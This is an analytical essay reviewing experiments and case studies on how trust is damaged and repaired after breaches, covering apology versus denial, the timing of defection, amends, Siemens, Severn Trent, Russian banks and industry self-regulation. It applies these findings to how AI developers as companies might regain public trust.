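| When the partner defected | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
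| Rounds 6 and 7 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Never | 0.88 | 0.83 |

In both experiments, students whose partner defected at the start cooperated significantly less than those whose partner defected late. Five good rounds before the breach gave clear protection in the second experiment but not in the first. A breach at the start also made students angriest, but their low opinion of the partner just after the breach, rather than their anger, statistically explained their later behaviour. If strangers' initial trust is only an assumption, as Kim and colleagues argue, a breach at the start destroys it before good experience can support it.

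Late breaches may also have done some harm. Lount and colleagues treat the last round as the clearest test of trust, because neither player can gain anything afterwards by staying on good terms. In the first experiment, 62% of students who had never seen a defection cooperated in that round, compared with 53% after an immediate breach and 49% after a late one. These differences could easily be due to chance. When both experiments were pooled, students who had experienced any breach cooperated less in the last round, but the effect was small, and its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, the usual choice for an effect that nobody predicted, would give about 0.08.

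The questionnaire after the first experiment is better evidence of lasting damage. On a seven-point scale, students rated a partner who had never defected at 6.28 for trustworthiness, one who had defected late at 5.07 and one who had defected immediately at 4.57. Students in the late group had kept cooperating almost without interruption even though they thought less of their partner. Customers who stay with a company after a scandal may also think less of it.

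The design does not completely isolate timing. When the last ten rounds began, the late group had seen 30 cooperative moves and the immediate group only 20, so the longer good record may explain some of the gap. All the students had also read a text praising cooperation before they started, which probably made an immediate defection more jarring. Lount and colleagues also acknowledge that ten rounds of a game cannot represent months or years of working with someone.

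Other evidence on timing is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Bottom and colleagues, defections after 15 cooperative rounds provoked more emotional reactions than defections after five, so a longer relationship may make betrayal more painful. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, two groups of 16 people worked with a robot that was reliable in one phase and unreliable in the other. They trusted it about equally in the reliable phase whether that phase came first (6.12) or second (5.88). With such small groups, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

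A bad first impression may also be less permanent than these results suggest. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews experiments in which people watched others decide whether to give a third person painful electric shocks for money. Observers were less certain about the character of those who readily took the money, and revised their opinion of them faster. According to the review, this keeps people alert to worse behaviour while letting them notice improvement.

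### A young industry's first failures

AI developers are new to most people, so their first widely known failures may do unusual damage. Whether a failure comes early depends on the community. A programmer who has used a company's tools for two years already has a good record to weigh against a scandal. Someone who first hears of the company through the scandal is in the same position as the students whose partner defected in round one, even if the company has behaved well for a decade. Most Americans had not yet formed a view of Anthropic in spring 2026, and Poortinga and Pidgeon found that bad news still counted for more than good news among undecided people.

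One company's failure may also reduce trust in others. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which a professional, such as a doctor, wrongly judged a situation to be safe. Participants lost trust in that professional and, to a lesser extent, in the profession generally. If the public sees AI developers as similar, people could distrust a new company because of a rival's failure.

Once people have formed a view, the same event can move their opinions further apart. According to Eiser and White, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), by Cvetkovich and colleagues, found that good news about nuclear managers raised trust more among people who already trusted them, while people who distrusted them found bad news more informative. The paper reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered.

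Bayes' rule alone would not produce that pattern. With the figures used earlier, a proven lie takes someone who is 90% sure of a company's honesty down to 31%, and someone who is 20% sure down to 1%. The trusting person should lose far more trust because they have more to lose. For distrustful people to react more strongly to bad news, the two groups must disagree about what happened or whether the report of it is true. Suppose a developer takes a month to disclose a security flaw. Someone who trusts the developer may assume that its engineers needed the time to find a fix, and so see almost no evidence of dishonesty, while someone who distrusts it sees a cover-up.

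If the developer instead delays a launch because of a failed safety test, the first person sees caution and the second sees a publicity stunt, or wonders what happened with the launches that weren't delayed. Openness should help most with people who have not yet taken a side.

Prior attitudes also limit how much a disaster changes people's views. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to new plants had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. A community that already trusts a developer may therefore forgive a serious failure, and one that distrusts it may give it little credit for years of good conduct.

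## What restores trust after a breach, according to experiments?

A company caught in a breach can apologise, deny the charge, refuse to comment, promise to do better, pay for the damage or change how it works. Experimenters have compared most of these responses, usually by asking students to judge a stranger. Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022) review four decades of this work in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* They count partial recovery as repair, so trust that falls from 6 to 2 on a seven-point scale and then rises to 3 has been partly repaired. To tell partial from complete repair, experimenters have to measure trust before the breach, after it and again after the response. Several of the best-known experiments measured it only after the response.

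Sharma and colleagues group explanations of how trust is repaired under three mechanisms. The attributional mechanism changes what people conclude about whoever broke their trust, perhaps that he didn't do it, or that he did but has changed. Under the social equilibrium mechanism, a breach upsets the standing of the two sides and the rules between them, and an apology, a penance or a punishment can restore both. The structural mechanism uses contracts, monitoring or incentives to make a repeat less likely, whatever the offender's character. A developer that let outsiders check whether it deletes users' data would be attempting structural repair.

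### An apology or a denial?

Kim and colleagues tested the attributional mechanism on 200 business students, who played managers hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her former employer had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. In half the versions, the employer said she had not known the tax code, and in the other half that she had done it deliberately. She then either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or she denied the charge and blamed office politics. The rest of the film was the same for everyone.

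Schema theory holds that one dishonest act weighs heavily in people's judgments and one incompetent act does not. If so, an apology should work better after an accusation of incompetence, and a denial after an accusation of dishonesty. The students' ratings of the applicant's integrity followed that pattern, with a standardised interaction coefficient (how much the better response depended on the accusation) of 0.44. The pattern was weaker for willingness to hire her (0.20) and for how much responsibility to give her (0.14). It did not appear for her perceived competence or for willingness to take risks with her.

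The table shows the results alongside those of a pilot study, in which 71 other students rated the applicant just before and just after hearing the accusation. All ratings are out of 7.

| Accusation and rating | Before | After accusation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence: her competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 4.46 |
| Incompetence: her integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
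| Incompetence: willingness to hire | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty: her integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Dishonesty: willingness to hire | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

When people were accused of dishonesty, a denial restored about three-quarters of the loss in perceived integrity, while an apology restored only a fifth. These fractions are rough because the ratings came from different groups of students, and the pilot group rated someone who had not yet had a chance to respond. Neither response fully restored willingness to hire the person.

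The incompetence rows are a little surprising, because apologising for a mistake helped the applicant's perceived competence barely more than denying it did. The apology mainly helped her perceived integrity, which returned to its starting level. Students seem to have taken the apology as a sign of honesty, but hardly as a sign that she would get the next tax return right.

The pilot also provides evidence on the prediction that breaches of integrity reduce trust more than breaches of competence, since the incorrect tax return was the same in both versions. As predicted, willingness to hire fell more after the charge of dishonesty (2.84 points) than after the charge of incompetence (2.02 points). But willingness to take risks with the applicant fell by 1.48 points in both cases.

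People can see the same breach as a mistake or a deliberate choice, so the accused party has a strong interest in which explanation they believe. A developer that kept conversations it had promised to delete would much prefer the public to blame a software bug than a decision to keep them.

### Refusing to comment

Companies under investigation often say nothing, sometimes on their lawyers' advice. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) expected silence to combine the weaknesses of apology and denial. They drew on Spinoza's idea that people believe a statement as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and a reason. Psychologists have found some support for this idea. A company that stays silent gives people no reason to reject a charge of dishonesty, and if the charge is incompetence, it doesn't show them that it will improve.

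They first showed the job interview to 102 graduate business students, adding a third version in which the applicant called the matter confidential and would not say whether the accusation was true. After the charge of dishonesty, students rated her integrity at 4.41 if she denied it, 3.57 if she declined to answer and 2.22 if she apologised. Students were much more willing to hire her after a denial (4.29) than after a refusal to answer (3.29) or an apology (3.06). After the charge of incompetence, declining to answer worked about as badly as denying it.

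A second experiment tested a breach of trust by a chief executive. 241 students in Singapore watched news clips in which he asked his workers to accept a 10% pay cut and promised to give up a payout of shares worth about a tenth of his own pay. A newspaper article then reported anonymous claims that he had received the shares anyway, because his contract made them impossible to take back. Half the students read that he had known this when he made the promise, and half read that he had not.

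Participants were much less willing to take risks with the executive who had supposedly known than with the one who had not. Willingness scores ranged from 2.39 to 2.83 for the first, depending on his response, and from 3.03 to 3.70 for the second. This supports the prediction about integrity more clearly than Kim and colleagues' pilot did.

Silence was the worst choice for the executive who had not known. Students rated his integrity at 3.60 after he refused to comment, compared with 3.99 after a denial and 4.70 after an apology. The case against silence is weaker for the executive who had known, because students were about as willing to take risks with him after he refused to comment (2.82) as after a denial (2.83). Ferrin and colleagues were right that silence is rarely the best response, but it was not consistently as bad as the worst response.

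### When the truth comes out

The applicant in the first film study might have been innocent, so students who believed her denial may have been right. In a second study by Kim and colleagues, 444 students saw the same interview and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board that either found her guilty or cleared her.

| Accusation and ruling | Integrity if she apologised | Integrity if she denied it | Hiring if she apologised | Hiring if she denied it |
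|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Incompetence, cleared | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, cleared | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

An applicant who made an honest mistake and lied about it ended with almost the same integrity rating (2.62) as one who admitted cheating on purpose (2.63). The lie turned a breach of competence into a breach of integrity. This may be the study's most useful result for an engineering team that has just found an embarrassing flaw.

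Participants rated an applicant who had cheated as equally low in integrity whether she lied about it or admitted it. Kim and colleagues call this pattern irrational and suggest that managers create stronger incentives for honesty. However, participants' willingness to hire her was 1.25 points lower if she lied than if she confessed.

Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of when a guilty applicant who cares only about being hired would do better to lie. If nobody finds out, a denial gains her 0.88 points more trust than an apology (4.45 against 3.57). If the board exposes her, it gains her 1.25 points less than an apology. The two responses do equally well on average when the chance of exposure is 0.88/(0.88 + 1.25), or about 41%. Below that, although she deserves less trust for lying, a denial gains her more on average than an apology.

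Listeners could protect themselves by asking how often a guilty party would deny the charge. Suppose an accusation leaves someone 60% sure of guilt, innocent people always deny, and guilty people deny four times in five. After a denial, the probability of guilt should fall only to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.40), or about 55%. The students in the first study reacted to denials much more strongly than this calculation justifies, although their ratings on a seven-point scale are not probabilities.

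### Two betrayals, then good conduct

In all these experiments, students judged someone who had wronged somebody else. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 participants suffer the breach themselves, with money at stake. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was really a script, which returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round.

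Some participants also received handwritten notes. Before each of the first two rounds, half of them read a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some read a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, or both, and others read neither. Everyone learned each round what the partner had returned or would have returned, so people who kept their money still saw the partner improve.

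To describe how trust came back, Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to each group. For rounds 3 to 6, the log-odds that a person passes the money in round r are

a + A − B·e^(−d(r−3)).

Here a is how trusting the person is compared with others, A is the level that trust approaches in the long run, B is how far trust is below that level in round 3, and d is the speed of recovery. In round 3 the exponential equals 1, so trust starts at A − B. The last term shrinks with each fair return, so trust rises towards A.

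For people who received no notes, the estimates are roughly A = 4.4, B = 7.4 and d = 0.75. A person of average trustfulness (a = 0) would have a 5% chance of passing the money in round 3, 70% in round 4, 94% in round 5 and 97% in round 6. The group average rises less sharply because some people are much more trusting than others.

The next table shows how the notes changed the share of people passing, in percentage points, compared with people who received none. The last column is a projection.

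| Note from the partner | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies before the betrayals | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| A promise afterwards | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| An apology afterwards | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

A promise restored trust quickly, but good conduct alone later restored it as much. The apology made no significant difference in any of these rounds. Lies made no significant difference in round 3, when hardly anyone trusted the partner anyway, but people who had read them regained trust far more slowly as the partner made fair returns. Lies also weakened the effect of a promise, which raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 points after the two false notes.

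Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". Their evidence that it recovers slowly is strong, since the 36-point gap in round 6 has a standard error of only 7. Their evidence that it never fully recovers is much weaker. They estimated long-run trust from the ceiling of a fitted curve and did not observe it, and participants had seen only three fair returns when they decided in round 6. On the log-odds scale, the estimated effect of lies on that ceiling is −4.02 with a standard error of 2.95, which the paper marks as significant only at the 10% level. Converted into probabilities, the same effect is significant at the 5% level. Because its significance depends on the choice of scale, this result does not show that the damage is permanent.

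According to the paper's abstract, trust fails to recover even when the liar both promises and apologises. The projected earnings imply that about 73% of participants who were lied to and then received a promise and an apology would eventually pass the money, compared with 86% of those who received the same promise and apology but were not lied to. That gap is a third as large as the one in the table, and its estimates are very imprecise.

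The final questionnaire suggests that behaviour can recover further than opinion. Participants rated the partner's trustworthiness at 3.48 out of 7 if they had received no notes, 4.77 if they had received a promise and 2.21 if they had received only lies. The promise therefore improved their opinion of the partner even though it no longer affected what they did with their money.

Trust is probably harder to recover outside the laboratory, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge. People who stop dealing with a company usually stop seeing how it behaves, so a customer who has closed an account won't notice a year of good conduct. This may be one reason for a company to promise something specific before customers leave.

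### When the accused is a company

*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) extended the comparison of apology and denial to a company. In the experiment, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read newspaper articles about an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. In one version, the allegations were unproven and the officials denied them. In the other, hidden-camera footage showed an official taking money from an executive. The company then either admitted the bribery and apologised or called the allegations groundless.

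When the evidence was weak, denial did better than apology on every measure. Students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology, and their willingness to trust it at 3.14 and 2.42. The researchers expected apology to do better among students who read about the footage. In that group, denial still did better on integrity, by 3.16 to 2.43, while ratings of ability and willingness to trust were about equal. They also report an advantage for denial on benevolence, but in the footage group it was only 0.32 points, too small to be convincing by itself.

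The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Students rated the strength of the footage evidence at 4.84 out of 7, so many of them must have thought the company might be innocent. Fuoli and colleagues also suggest that Swedes, who live in one of the world's least corrupt countries, may have found it hard to believe that a Swedish firm paid bribes. Nobody measured trust before the scandal or before the company's reply, so the experiment shows which response left trust higher but not how much trust either one repaired.

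A preregistered experiment with 204 employees in Switzerland suggests that an apology can restore more trust than a denial (Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade, 2025, *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*). The employees imagined that a job applicant might join their team. Her former employer said that she had sent sensitive information to a whole department instead of to her supervisor. Participants rated their trust in her at 5.34 out of 7 when she apologised, and at 4.58 when she denied it and blamed unclear instructions.

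Maliqi and colleagues then told everyone that the applicant's dedication had helped keep a local volleyball club going. They expected this good news to help her more if she had already made a good impression by apologising. It did not, and on the simplest question about trust it helped her slightly more if she had denied the charge. But it did not close the gap between the two responses, so the effect of choosing the wrong one outlasted the interview.

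The Swiss and Swedish results are consistent once we account for the type of breach. The misdirected email in the Swiss study is a breach of competence, and Kim and colleagues also found that apology works better than denial for such breaches. The bribery in the Swedish study is a breach of integrity. The Swiss study didn't test a breach of integrity, so it can't show that apology would have worked better than denial in that case.

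The effect of a denial also depends on the evidence of guilt. Denial did best when the charge was hearsay, and the footage eliminated its advantage on willingness to trust. When the accountancy board confirmed the charge, students preferred to hire the applicant who had confessed, even if she had cheated deliberately. A denial works by keeping people unsure of guilt, so it should help less as they become more certain. A developer accused by one anonymous former employee can deny the charge more plausibly than one whose internal messages have been published, whether or not it is guilty.

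An apology conveys both guilt and an intention to reform, and researchers disagree about which matters more. Kim and colleagues theorize that after an integrity breach, the admission of guilt counts for more. Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily*, conclude that when companies apologize, people give more weight to signs of reform.

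Part of the explanation may be that the experiments tested different kinds of apology. In Kim and colleagues' film, the applicant apologised and also said that the error would not happen again, which signalled reform. Schweitzer and colleagues tested the apology and the promise separately, and only the promise had an effect. Their apology expressed regret and self-reproach but included no explanation or offer to make good the loss, so it showed very little about future behaviour.

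Companies may also find it easier to signal reform than individuals do. People tend to see dishonesty as part of a person's character, which an apology can't change. A company can dismiss the executives responsible, publish new rules and let an outside committee enforce them. In 2004, Kim and colleagues proposed testing such responses because only organisations can use them.

### Making amends

A party that plans to cheat again can apologise as fluently as one that doesn't. *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, by Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), tested whether substantive amends do more than words to restore cooperation after a breach in a repeated game. Some participants received only an explanation or apology, while others also received amends. Explanations and apologies helped somewhat, but amends rebuilt cooperation more effectively.

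After short interactions, acknowledging the breach worked better than denying it. Kim and colleagues report that denial worked better after longer ones, perhaps because people give a partner with a good record some benefit of the doubt. A community that has had good dealings with a developer for years might therefore be more ready to believe its denials, including false ones, than a community that has just met it.

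Amends can work through all three mechanisms at once, by suggesting that the offender has changed, restoring some balance between the two sides, and making the next breach less profitable. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* reports two experiments on the first mechanism. Extensive apologies, compensation and structural change each led people to think the cause of the breach was unlikely to recur, and people then saw the offender as fairer and trusted it more.

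In the earlier example, a company earns 1 in each period of good conduct and 4 in a period when it betrays its customers. If customers forgive it immediately after an apology, each betrayal leaves it 3 better off, so it profits by repeating the cycle. A penance of more than 3 removes the gain. If customers detect only half of its betrayals, the penance has to exceed 6. A developer that refunds a month's fees after misusing data for a year may be sincere, but it could easily have gained more from the misuse than it refunded.

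Apologies may also lose value as they become more common. Szanton and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by Okimoto and colleagues, who reminded some participants how many prominent people and institutions now apologise. Those participants were more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find it satisfying. If every AI developer apologises after every failure, customers will learn little from an apology and will have to look at what the company pays or changes.

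## How have organisations and industries won back trust?

After a fraud or a fatal accident, a company's leaders may not know what happened, whereas the job applicant in the film experiments knew whether she had falsified the tax return. This is one reason Gillespie and Dietz warn against applying findings about two people to organisations, where a failure usually has several causes. Weak management and poor controls, for example, let a single trader, Nick Leeson, bring down Barings Bank. A company therefore has to investigate before it can explain what happened. This can take years, and in the meantime journalists, regulators and former staff give the public their own versions.

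Gillespie and Dietz do not regard denial as a credible response, partly because they consider only failures for which the organisation bears at least some responsibility. In the experiments where denial worked well, the accused might have been innocent.

After such a failure, a company has two tasks. One is to restrain distrust by removing whatever caused the failure, so that people stop expecting a repeat. The other is to demonstrate trustworthiness by apologising, compensating people and keeping new promises. It needs to do both, because an apology doesn't prevent another fraud and the victims of the last one get nothing from a stricter audit rule.

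Gillespie and Dietz divide trust repair into four stages. In the immediate response, leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and stop anything that is still doing harm. During diagnosis, investigators look for causes throughout the organisation. They miss some of the causes if they rush, but rumours spread if they take too long. In the reform stage, the organisation makes changes, offers any compensation and apologises in full, now that it knows what to apologise for. The reforms have to be consistent with each other, because an ethics code achieves little if staff still earn bonuses for hitting targets regardless of how they do it. The last stage is to evaluate whether the reforms worked.

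Gillespie and Dietz offered the stages as propositions to test, and only for employees' trust. Applying them to a developer's users or to a national public goes beyond what they proposed. Employees may leak the truth if the official explanation differs from what they saw at work. Outsiders would probably believe a false diagnosis for longer, and they might never notice a genuine reform.

Researchers also disagree about what works after a breach of integrity. Gillespie and Dietz expect controls to work better than displays of good character, since a dishonest company can fake those displays. Sitkin and Roth, cited by Bachmann and colleagues, take the opposite view, that formal rules repair trust after failures of competence but not after failures of values.

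### Six mechanisms and their limits

Bachmann and colleagues group the ways of restoring trust into six mechanisms and argue that none is enough by itself.

A *shared explanation* is an account of the failure that most people can accept, often produced by a public inquiry. But an inquiry may find worse wrongdoing than anyone expected, as inquiries into child abuse in British and Australian institutions did. Leaders may also blame a few prominent people so that nobody looks at the rest of the organisation.

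*Relational acts*, such as apologies, compensation and punishment, address the victims' anger and sense of injustice. But punishment may do little harm to a powerful person. After the Royal Bank of Scotland needed a £45 billion bailout, its former chief executive, Fred Goodwin, lost his knighthood but kept a pension of £342,500 a year.

*Regulation and control* make misconduct harder or less worthwhile. Companies seem to regain more trust when they adopt controls voluntarily, because obeying an imposed rule shows little about their intentions. Governments also find it hard to impose strict rules on an industry that can threaten to move abroad.

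An *ethical culture* influences what people do when nobody enforces the rules. Cycling had banned doping long before the Lance Armstrong scandal, but riders doped anyway, partly because they believed everyone else did. Leaders find a bad culture very hard to change, and outsiders can hardly tell whether it has changed.

Transparency lets people judge a company for themselves, but only if they believe it has disclosed the bad news along with the good. They need some trust in the company before its disclosures can create more. A developer that publishes the results of ten safety tests has this problem if readers suspect it ran thirty.

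The last mechanism is *trust transference*, in which the public's trust in one party may pass to another associated with it. During its bribery scandal, the German engineering company Siemens hired Michael Hershman, a co-founder of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, as an adviser. The public's distrust of Siemens might also pass to him, which gives respected people a reason to refuse such jobs.

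### Siemens and the cost of strict rules

Police raided Siemens' headquarters in Munich in November 2006. Investigators found more than €2.3 billion in suspicious payments and learned that the company had been bribing officials for over three decades to win contracts. The chief executive and the chairman denied knowing about the bribes, and both resigned in 2007. Fines, unpaid taxes and professional fees cost Siemens about $2.5 billion.

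*Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* (Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer, 2015) lists 43 measures Siemens took in response. Thirteen were changes to its rules and nine were forms of monitoring. The company also sanctioned about 500 employees, offered an amnesty to staff who came forward, and built a compliance department of almost 900 people. Under its settlement with the US authorities, it accepted a former German finance minister, Theo Waigel, as an outside monitor.

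To see whether trust recovered, Eberl and colleagues analysed 458 newspaper articles for what outsiders and employees said about the company. The outsiders, mainly shareholders' representatives, anti-corruption groups and journalists, expressed strong distrust from 2006 until some point in 2008, when their views became more positive. Employees' expressions of distrust also faded after the middle of 2008, but clear expressions of trust did not replace them.

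Eberl and colleagues suggest that the new rules help explain both results. Siemens issued a ten-page guideline on gifts and invitations in 2007. The vice-president of Transparency International's German branch thought it was right to start with too many rules, but a works council representing employees called the guideline totally impracticable. One journalist asked whether staff could still drink coffee with a business partner without coming under suspicion. Siemens spent much of the next four years simplifying the rules.

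Bribery is a breach of integrity, so the outsiders' reaction fits Gillespie and Dietz's view of controls better than Sitkin and Roth's. But the outsiders didn't have to work under the rules. A developer that responded to a data leak by requiring every engineer to get approval for routine work might face the same split between the public and its staff.

Newspaper articles are a weak measure of trust, however. Reporters lose interest in old scandals, so complaints can disappear from the papers without anyone changing their mind. Siemens's top score for compliance and risk management in a 2009 sustainability index is also part of the evidence for its recovery. But another ratings body had described the company as a model of anti-corruption practice in 2005, a year before the raid.

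### Two boards and one scandal

The British utility Severn Trent Water offers a rare comparison because two successive boards dealt with its scandal in opposite ways. The company serves about four million homes and businesses, which cannot switch supplier. The regulator Ofwat sets its prices and targets using performance data the company itself reports. From 2000 to 2005, some of that data was false.

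An employee reported the manipulation internally in 2004. The board put him through a disciplinary hearing, and senior managers repeatedly reworked the auditors' report on his claims before Ofwat received an edited summary. He took his evidence to a newspaper, which accused the company of a £75 million fraud.

Most of the board left in early 2005. A year later, the new leaders learned that the customer relations department had been falsifying data too, and had kept a second set of procedure manuals to show inspectors. This time the company alerted Ofwat, handed over the incriminating documents and apologised. It volunteered £10.6 million in refunds to customers and did not contest Ofwat's £35.8 million fine. In 2008 a criminal court fined it a further £2 million, half of what it might have paid without its early guilty plea and cooperation.

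Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey (2014) conclude in *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* that the old board's defensiveness made matters worse and that the new board's openness helped. The first conclusion is fairly convincing, since the employee went to the press only after the company had rejected his claims. The second is harder to establish, because the leaders changed along with the response. The new leaders could admit guilt while pointing out that those responsible had gone. Founders who still run the AI company they started would find it harder to apologise, because they could not say the same.

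The company's service certainly improved. In the table, a positive leakage figure means that the company lost more water than its target allowed.

| Year | Customer service score (out of 38) | Written complaints | Leakage against target (million litres a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 38 | 30,604 | 0 |
| 2005–06 | 4 | 36,239 | +17 |
| 2006–07 | 4 | 68,874 | +19 |
| 2007–08 | 20 | 45,710 | −9 |
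| 2008–09 | 38 | 27,099 | −8 |
| 2009–10 | 37 | 20,895 | −3 |

The perfect score in the first row was based on misleading data, so some of the apparent collapse in 2005–06 may reflect more honest reporting. The leakage figure is also somewhat suspect, because it exactly matched the target at the end of a period of deceit.

More importantly, these performance figures show renewed ability, but nobody asked customers whether they trusted the company. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey infer a recovery in trust from the figures, praise from a consumer body, an industry award in 2009 and interviews with five senior managers and one union official. Two of the three had also proposed one of the theories they were testing. Within a year of the award, an audit uncovered serious reporting problems, including fabricated results, in a laboratory belonging to a sister business.

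Both cases fit the prediction that repair takes costly, checkable reform as well as words. We can't tell from them which reforms mattered, because each company made many changes at once and trust may have recovered partly with time. Eberl and colleagues also chose Siemens partly because it had become a model of how to deal with bribery. To learn how often the same steps fail, researchers would have to study companies that took them and stayed distrusted.

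### When the state owns the bank

*Institutions and the Vicious Circle of Distrust* (Spicer and Pyle, 2003) describes how Russian households lost trust in private banks after the Soviet Union collapsed. Early experiences of fraud and loss led them to doubt that the banks would honour their contracts, and the banks kept losing trust through the 1990s. The earlier calculation of when a company keeps its promises suggests how this distrust could sustain itself. A bank with few depositors earns little from good conduct and so has less to lose by cheating, which gives savers more reason to stay away.

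The Russian state tried to bring savers back by regulating private banks and by owning banks itself. In *Trust in the State and Participation in the Russian Bank Deposit Market*, Spicer and Okhmatovskiy surveyed more than 2,400 Russians and found that trust in state ownership had different causes and consequences from trust in state regulation. Bachmann and colleagues write that state ownership had an effect beyond that of regulation, because savers thought the rules were more likely to change than the ownership. Ibragimova, Kuzina and Vernikov report in *Which banks do Russian households (dis-)trust more?* that households trust state-controlled banks, particularly the giant Sberbank, more than private ones.

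Trust transference could explain this. People's use of private banks depended on their trust in regulation, which depended on their trust in the government. Their use of state-owned banks depended on their trust in the state bank, which depended on their trust in the president. The survey shows that state ownership reassured some savers more than regulation did, but it compared different people and did not track anyone's trust as it recovered.

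Figures on trust in Russian banks over several years conflict. The Moscow Times' *Russians' Trust in Banks Plummets in Economic Turmoil* (2015) reports polls in which the share of Russians who fully or mostly trusted banks fell from 74% in 2014 to 56% in April 2015, during a currency crisis and Western sanctions. State ownership of the largest banks did not prevent that fall. Yet *Quantitative Assessment of Trust Evidence from Russian Banking Sector* (2022) describes an index of trust that rose almost continuously from 2014 to 2019.

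The index relies on signs such as growth in deposits and digital bank accounts. But people can open an account to receive their wages even if they don't trust the bank.

A government stake in an AI developer might work similarly, but its effect would depend on what people thought of the government. In the United States, where few people trust the government to regulate AI responsibly, a stake could easily lower trust in the company.

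### One firm's accident, every firm's problem

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide's reputation was still poor two decades later. Gillespie and Dietz attribute this largely to a belief among victims' groups and much of the public that the company had never properly apologised or made fair amends. Other chemical companies had a reputation problem too, although they had played no part in the disaster.

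Spillover is a change in trust in one firm caused by another firm's actions. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King looked for something close to it in the share prices of US chemical companies. When one company had an accident, other companies' share prices tended to fall too, especially those in a similar line of business.

Spillover gives firms a common interest in safety, but each would rather its rivals paid for it. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and a safety measure costs each firm that adopts it 3. Each adoption saves that firm 2 in expected losses from accidents and saves each of its nine rivals 0.3. The industry therefore gains 2 + 9 × 0.3 = 4.7 for an outlay of 3, but the firm that pays is 1 worse off. Even if all ten firms promise to adopt the measure, each gains 1 by breaking its promise. A penalty of more than 1 for breaking it would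 remove that incentive.

The US chemical industry first tried to win back trust with promises. In 1988 its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required all members to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. At first the association did not require outside checks, and it expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used official records of toxic emissions to test the programme's results. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members, and that companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to take part. Barnett and King found that after the programme began, an accident at one firm did less damage to other firms' share prices.

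These findings suggest that Responsible Care protected the industry's standing without making its members cleaner. But share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, which depends partly on how likely they think new regulation is. They don't measure whether people living beside a chemical plant trusted its owner.

Investors may also have had good reason to worry less. In two papers from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimates that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. A voluntary programme could work for accidents and fail for pollution because an explosion hurts the company that causes it and makes the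 news, while a slow release of chemicals may do neither.

### Inspections with consequences

The US nuclear industry went much further. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year, and all of them joined. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. Chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. A government regulator backs up the institute and can shut a plant down.

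Joseph Rees tells the institute's early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. In 1987 the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

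Safety improved. A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The institute was not solely responsible, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The public, however, could hardly give the industry credit for inspections whose results it never saw. The institute keeps its plant ratings confidential, and when a campaign group sued to obtain reports that the institute had given to the regulator, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold them. In 1993, Slovic was still using nuclear power as a leading example of how societies lose trust in those who manage dangerous technologies. Secrecy was not the only reason for this distrust, since the Chernobyl disaster had also happened by then.

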